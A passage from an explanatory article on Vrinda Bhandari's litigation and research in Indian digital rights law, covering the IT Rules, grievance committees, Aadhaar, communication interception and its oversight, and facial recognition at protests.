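The government defends the rules as protection for users. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, told Parliament that the aim was an open, safe and accountable internet, and that more people were encountering disinformation and crime as more Indians came online. Few people would call that aim illegitimate, but it does not settle whether the Act lets a ministry regulate news sites, or whether safety requires every large messaging service to trace its users' messages.

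Petitioners had filed cases in several High Courts, and the government asked for a single forum to avoid conflicting judgments. In March 2024 the Supreme Court transferred the cases to the Delhi High Court, which decided that October to hear the challenges to Part III first.

The case has moved slowly since. On 8 January 2026 the Delhi High Court had 24 petitions before it, and Bhandari and Gupta were again listed for their two. The judges sent all 24 to another bench for 16 January and specified that Justice Tejas Karia should not sit on it. They gave no reason, but the November 2024 order lists an advocate named Tejas Karia for WhatsApp, one of the petitioners. Judges normally step aside from cases they have argued as advocates.

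LiveLaw has since petitioned the Delhi High Court in a separate case to restore access in India to two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. The petition also concerns mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules. The court issued notice on 19 November 2026, LiveLaw (2026) reported.

### Her objection to the grievance committees

The government amended the rules in October 2022 to create grievance appellate committees, which hear users' appeals against platforms' decisions. That December, Bhandari criticised the committees in *Regulating Information Technology Intermediaries*, an article for The India Forum. She accepted that platforms need regulation because they serve as a public square, but she thought the government should not control the body that decides what stays online.

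Her main objection was to how members are appointed. The government chooses them, and the amendment set no minimum qualifications or selection process. It also did not provide for an all-party selection panel or for the committees' financial independence. An activist whose post criticises a minister could therefore depend on people chosen by that minister's government. Bhandari described committees of five, including two independent members, while *India's New Social Media Guidelines* (Nachiappan, 2022) describes three-person panels. Her objection applies to either size, because the government also appoints the "independent" members.

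She also pointed out that neither the platform nor the person who wrote a post has a right to be heard before a committee rules on it, and she doubted that the committees could handle the number of appeals. One large platform had reported about 4.7 million complaints in September 2022. If 1% of those users appealed, the committees would get nearly 50,000 cases a month from that platform alone. The government later set up three committees, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies appointment of Grievance Appellate Committees under IT Rules 2021*, so each would get more than 15,000 of those cases a month. The 1% is an assumption, but even a tenth as many appeals would leave little time for each post.

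The committees can also help users, since someone whose post a company has wrongly deleted can appeal outside the company without going to court. Bhandari's criticism is strongest when the government has an interest in the post, and weaker in ordinary disputes, such as one over a cancelled account.

The same amendment told platforms to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting ten broad categories of material, including anything "patently false". Bhandari argued that this encourages platforms to remove too much. A platform that leaves up an unlawful post may lose its safe harbour, but it faces no comparable penalty for deleting a lawful one. She wanted the government to repeal both the 2021 rules and the amendment, and to put any replacement through Parliament.

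### Criminal defamation

Bhandari also worked on the challenge to criminal defamation, for a petitioner whom The Caravan does not name. The offence carries up to two years in prison in India, and truth is a defence only if the speaker also shows that publication was for the public good. The petitioners argued that a damages claim is enough to protect reputation, and that the risk of prison deters legitimate criticism.

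The Supreme Court upheld the offence of criminal defamation in May 2016, in *Subramanian Swamy v. Union of India*. The judges treated reputation as part of the right to life under Article 21, so they saw the case as a conflict between two fundamental rights. They also relied on Article 19, which lists defamation among the permitted grounds for restricting speech, and held that this was not limited to civil claims. They considered the offence proportionate because the law defines it and provides exceptions, including for fair comment on public officials.

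The wording of Article 19 supports the state's power to restrict defamation, but it gives less guidance on whether prison is necessary when a court can already award damages. India's new criminal code, in force since July 2024, keeps the offence and the two-year maximum prison term but adds community service as an alternative punishment.

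## Her research and published views on identity and surveillance law

Bhandari's research is mostly about how laws should be designed, which courts rarely get to do even when they strike one down. She focuses on who should approve an intrusion on someone's privacy and what the affected person can do if the decision was wrong. She wrote much of this research with economists and policy researchers.

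### Rules that UIDAI left for later

Bhandari wrote her main critique of the Aadhaar Act with the economist Renuka Sane. They argued that Parliament had handed too many decisions to UIDAI without holding it to account and given people few ways to get mistakes corrected.

The Aadhaar Act let UIDAI settle important matters by regulation, including what counts as biometric information and how UIDAI may share a person's data. UIDAI issued regulations in September 2016, but they often deferred these decisions again. Bhandari and Sane (2017), in *Is Aadhaar grounded in adequate law and regulations?*, counted 51 uses of the phrase "specified by the Authority". The Authority is UIDAI, so it had in effect delegated these matters to its "future self".

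Under one regulation, UIDAI would remove duplicates and carry out unspecified "other checks" before issuing a number. Under another, UIDAI "may" specify an information security policy. As far as Bhandari and Sane knew, it had not done so by March 2017, when more than 1.1 billion people had already enrolled.

The count slightly overstates the problem because, as Bhandari and Sane accepted, some of the 51 concern fees or technical standards, which an agency can reasonably settle later. They objected to leaving open how UIDAI would collect, store and share personal data, since Parliament cannot constitutionally delegate essential policy decisions. Under the Act, UIDAI could add a new kind of biometric data by regulation. It had not used that power, according to The Regulatory Review's *India's Aadhaar Needs Checks and Balances*, which summarises a separate paper by the pair. They still thought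 Parliament should make that choice.

They also argued in that paper that UIDAI had conflicting roles, because it ran the central database and regulated the organisations that used it. Only UIDAI could bring a criminal complaint if someone tampered with the database, but it was also responsible for keeping the database secure, so reporting a break-in would have meant publicising its own failure. The Act did not require UIDAI to tell people when their data had leaked, so the victims were unlikely to draw attention to the leak either.

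### One complaint under the original Act

A widow whose pension depends on her Aadhaar number could lose it if UIDAI deactivates the number after an agency reports a problem with her enrolment. UIDAI does not have to hear her side first, and she would learn of the decision only afterwards.

A woman left without a pension for months can call UIDAI's contact centre, but the regulations do not say how the centre should handle her complaint, how long it may take or who makes the final decision. She could go to a regional office, but there are only eight, all in major cities. She has no right of appeal under the Act and no right to compensation for those months.

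Suppose a woman who has just lost her pension then discovers that someone at the enrolment agency gave her details to a stranger. That is a crime under the Aadhaar Act, but a criminal court can act only on a complaint from UIDAI or someone UIDAI has authorised. If UIDAI decides that the case is not worth pursuing, there will be no prosecution. She could still file a writ petition against UIDAI in a High Court, but she would struggle to pay for it without her pension.

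Parliament fixed part of this in 2019. In *Governing ID*, a case study of Aadhaar, Bhandari explains that individuals can now complain to a criminal court about several offences, as the Supreme Court had recommended in 2018. The widow could therefore report the disclosure herself. UIDAI kept sole control over complaints about the remaining offences, which include breaking into the central database and tampering with its data. Bhandari and Sane had seen the clearest conflict of interest in these cases.

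The amendments also created civil penalties, with an adjudicator and an appeal tribunal, but only UIDAI can start a case. They did more to protect people whose data the authorities want to see. A court order to disclose someone's identity information must now come from a High Court judge, who must first hear that person, and the order cannot cover fingerprints or iris scans. For disclosures on national security grounds, Parliament required approval from a more senior official but did not add a judge, although the Supreme Court had said one should be involved.

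None of this would have restored the widow's pension. She still had no right to a hearing before UIDAI deactivated her number, or to an appeal or compensation afterwards.

### Eighteen questions about Aadhaar

Bhandari wrote *Governing ID* for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation that was comparing digital identity schemes around the world. The centre's framework has 18 questions. Ten concern the rule of law, such as whether a statute defines who may use the system. Four concern rights, such as whether the system excludes people. The last four concern whether its designers prepared for things to go wrong.

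Aadhaar did reasonably well on some criteria. It had a legitimate aim and, since 2016, a statute behind it, although UIDAI had already issued numbers for about six years without one. It did worse on independent oversight, because no outside body regulated UIDAI and India had no data protection law at the time.

Bhandari also found that the right to leave the scheme was partly theoretical. Children enrolled by their parents may opt out when they turn 18, but they need an Aadhaar number again to pay income tax or claim a state benefit. The Act does not specify whether UIDAI must delete the data of those who leave.

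Bhandari cites mixed evidence on how often Aadhaar excludes people from welfare. In a government economic survey, fingerprint checks and other authentication failed up to 49% of the time in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan. But in a large 2019 survey by the consultancy Dalberg, only 2.5% of respondents had gone without a key welfare service for reasons related to Aadhaar. Both figures can be true because someone whose fingerprint fails can try again, and the government had told departments to provide a fallback. In the Dalberg survey, 22% had gone without a service for other reasons, such as not knowing how to get it. Aadhaar was therefore a fairly small part of the exclusion problem, though homeless and third-gender people were disproportionately affected.

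UIDAI admitted to the Supreme Court that none of its officials check whether the documents people show at enrolment are genuine. A fingerprint match can therefore show that a customer is the person who enrolled, but not that the name and address are real.

The framework is better at finding faults than at deciding whether a scheme is worthwhile. None of the 18 questions asks how many people benefited from the scheme. A large part of the government's case for Aadhaar is that many Indians previously had no accepted identity document and struggled to open a bank account or get aid.

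### How an interception request worked in 2018

In her research on surveillance, Bhandari asks similar questions about the police and intelligence agencies. She worked with Rishab Bailey, Smriti Parsheera and Faiza Rahman, technology policy researchers at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy in Delhi. *Use of personal data by intelligence and law enforcement agencies* (Bailey et al., 2018) compares Indian surveillance law with the Puttaswamy judgment and with practice abroad.

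In 2018, the Telegraph Act of 1885 allowed police to listen to a suspect's phone calls only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety, and only for certain purposes, such as protecting state security or preventing incitement to an offence. The police agency would send a request to the Home Secretary of the central or state government, a senior civil servant who was supposed to approve it only if there was no other reasonable way to get the information. However, one order could cover a whole "class of persons", so it might reach people who were not suspected of anything.

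The phone company would then carry out the interception. Later, a committee of senior officials would check whether the order had been lawful. Nobody would tell the suspect. If the case went to trial, the judge could admit the recordings even if the police had obtained them illegally.

No judge was involved before the trial, and the officials had very little time for each order. *India's communication surveillance through the Puttaswamy lens* (Bhandari, Parsheera and Rahman, 2018) cites an average of 7,500 to 9,000 phone interception orders a month from the central government alone. In *The Pegasus Case Must be Used to Press for Change* (2021), an article for The India Forum, Bhandari pointed out that the review committee met once every two months, so it had 15,000 to 18,000 orders to consider at each meeting. An eight-hour meeting would allow less than two seconds per order. The officials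 may have relied on staff to pick out doubtful cases, but outsiders cannot tell because the government does not publish the committee's results.

*The Surveillance Law Landscape in India and the Impact of Puttaswamy* (Kakkar, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a report Bhandari co-wrote with seven others, explains that the Information Technology Act does not require a public emergency or a threat to public safety for officials to intercept someone's data. They can order interception to investigate any offence, however minor.

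The government was also building a Centralised Monitoring System to connect agencies directly to phone and internet networks. By March 2017 it had commissioned 18 of 21 planned regional centres. It said the system would make access faster and more secure by cutting out manual work at the phone companies. Bhandari and colleagues objected that this also cut out the only people outside government who saw each request. They considered the system disproportionate even if nobody misused it, because it put everyone's communications within reach. A judge might well want evidence of misuse before accepting that argument. Their other objection is harder to answer, because the system rested on the terms of telecom licences, which are contracts, and Puttaswamy requires a law.

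They accepted that ordering the decryption of one suspect's device could be the least intrusive option, but opposed making companies weaken encryption for everyone.

### The same request under their proposals

The four authors set out eleven proposals in a summary of the paper. The officer's request would first go to an independent privacy officer inside the agency, who would review it in writing. It would then go to a judge, either in a special court or on an independent body such as a data protection authority. The judge would decide whether the interception was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and how long it could last. In an emergency, the agency could start intercepting immediately, and a judge would review the decision afterwards.

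The phone company could question an order that seemed too broad and could publish the number of orders it received. After the interception ended, the agency would have to tell the suspect, unless the judge agreed to a delay. The suspect could then challenge the interception, and a trial court would have to reject evidence gathered in breach of the law.

Notice is probably the most important of these changes after judicial oversight. People cannot use a right to complain if they never learn that the police listened to their calls. The authors also wanted to let people sue on a reasonable suspicion of surveillance, which would have helped petitioners like those in the Pegasus case.

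A government committee under a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna, had just proposed that district judges approve intelligence agencies' requests in closed hearings, but it left the proposal out of its draft data protection bill and recommended a separate law later. Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues (2018) argued in *Placing surveillance reforms in the data protection debate* that the committee should have proposed amendments to existing laws straight away because the surveillance was already happening.

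### The case for leaving it to officials

There are good arguments for executive approval. A Home Secretary sees intelligence from several agencies and can compare a new request with what they already know, while a judge would see one file and hear only one side. Every extra person who handles a request could leak it. Telling a suspect about an interception, even months later, could expose an informant or warn the suspect's associates.

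In 1997, the Supreme Court upheld the Telegraph Act's interception power and accepted executive approval of interceptions, but required procedural safeguards. The security argument for surveillance became stronger after the authorities failed to prevent the Mumbai attacks of November 2008. According to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, India responded with several new systems to help its agencies share information, including the Centralised Monitoring System.

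These arguments are strongest while an interception is under way, and the proposals allow for that with emergency powers and delayed notice. The arguments do much less to justify keeping the totals secret, as the government did when it refused information requests for the number of orders between 2016 and 2018. A suspect who learns that officials approved 9,000 interceptions in a month still cannot tell from that figure whether he was a target.

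A more practical objection is that judges might not cope with the workload, and Bhandari's early work on court delay makes this hard to ignore. If fifty judges shared the central government's orders, each would get 150 to 180 a month, or about seven or eight every working day. Judges who did nothing else could manage that, but India would have to appoint them or take them from courts that are already behind. Judicial approval can also become a formality. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that critics fault the US foreign intelligence court for lacking transparency and accountability.

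Kakkar and colleagues give a legal reason to prefer judges anyway, based on the necessity step of proportionality. The police would hear the same calls whether officials or someone independent approved the interception, so independent approval protects privacy better with little drawback, unless the government can show that it would hinder investigations. This argument works well for a planned investigation but less well when an hour's delay matters.

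### What the new laws changed

Parliament replaced the Telegraph Act with the Telecommunications Act 2023, and the government issued new interception rules in December 2024. Home Secretaries still approve interception orders, and committees of officials still review them. The Internet Governance Project (2024) criticised the new rules for leaving out protections for telecom companies, dating from 2007, that were meant to prevent unauthorised interception. It feared that companies would be more willing to comply with unlawful requests, and called for judicial oversight. The Information Technology Act's separate power to intercept data remains in place.

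The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gave India a general data protection law, which Bhandari had wanted for years. But it allows the government broad exemptions for national security and public order. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, argues that these exemptions permit bulk data collection without proper checks and so may fail the proportionality test.

Bhandari had made much the same criticism of the 2019 version of the bill, which would have let the government exempt an agency whenever this was "expedient". An exempt agency would not even have had to keep the data secure. Neither of the 2023 Acts requires that a judge approve an interception beforehand or that the person concerned be notified afterwards.

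### Her argument after Pegasus

Bhandari's 2021 article for The India Forum is the best guide to her own views on surveillance, because she wrote it alone. She argued, as her clients did in court, that infecting a phone with Pegasus is hacking and that no national security exception makes it legal. But she thought a ruling on Pegasus would not be enough, because the ordinary system of interception was also failing.

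Bhandari wanted independent oversight of surveillance orders and thought the Constitution now required it. She relied on the 2018 Aadhaar judgment, in which the Supreme Court said a judge should help decide whether to disclose data from the Aadhaar database for national security. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *India's Expanding Surveillance Scheme Violates the Right to Privacy* offers a similar reading of the judgment. That reading is plausible, since listening to someone's calls is at least as intrusive as looking up their identity data. But the Aadhaar case was not about interception, and the 1997 ruling on interception still stands. When she wrote, petitions challenging the interception system had been before the Supreme Court since 2019 without a substantive hearing.

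Bhandari also wanted courts to reject illegally obtained evidence. At present a police force that ignores the rules can still win a conviction, so it has little reason to follow them. Some guilty people would go free under this change, but she argued that the justice system should put fairness to the individual ahead of efficiency, and that some friction in surveillance is good in a democracy.

Excluding evidence would do little to restrain an intelligence agency that never intends to prosecute anyone. For such agencies, Bhandari proposed a law setting out their powers and making them answerable to someone outside the government. The Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, traces its origin to an 1887 government order, and its foreign counterpart traces its origin to a 1968 order. Manish Tewari, a Congress MP, introduced a bill to regulate the agencies in 2011, but it lapsed.

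### Facial recognition at protests

Bhandari's research on surveillance is mainly about interception and identity databases, but some of its arguments are relevant to police use of facial recognition. In August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a petition from A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament, against the use of this technology at a student protest at Jantar Mantar in Delhi. The Hitavada's *SC agrees to hear plea against Police's use of 'facial recognition'* (2026) names Menaka Guruswamy and Subhash Chandran K.R., not Bhandari, as his lawyers. Guruswamy told the judges that the police had scanned protesters' faces using special spectacles and a vehicle, and that private companies held the data.

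Rahim wants the Court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful protests until Parliament passes a law to regulate it. Bhandari, Parsheera and Rahman had made a similar objection to the Centralised Monitoring System.

On 3 November 2026 the Court issued notice on a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Jain (2026) reported in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in a public place. In July the central government had told the Delhi High Court that the police routinely film every protest, and had called the claim to privacy in public "ironical", according to Thapliyal (2026) in *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*.

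In her 2021 article, Bhandari quoted a US Supreme Court opinion relevant to Justice Bagchi's question, although she was writing about surveillance in general. According to the opinion, people's privacy before computers depended less on the law than on how much time and money it took to watch them. An officer could always film a crowd at Jantar Mantar, but would have needed a lot of help to identify everyone in it. Facial recognition removes most of that work, so the fact that the police have always filmed protests does not settle whether they may identify everyone there.
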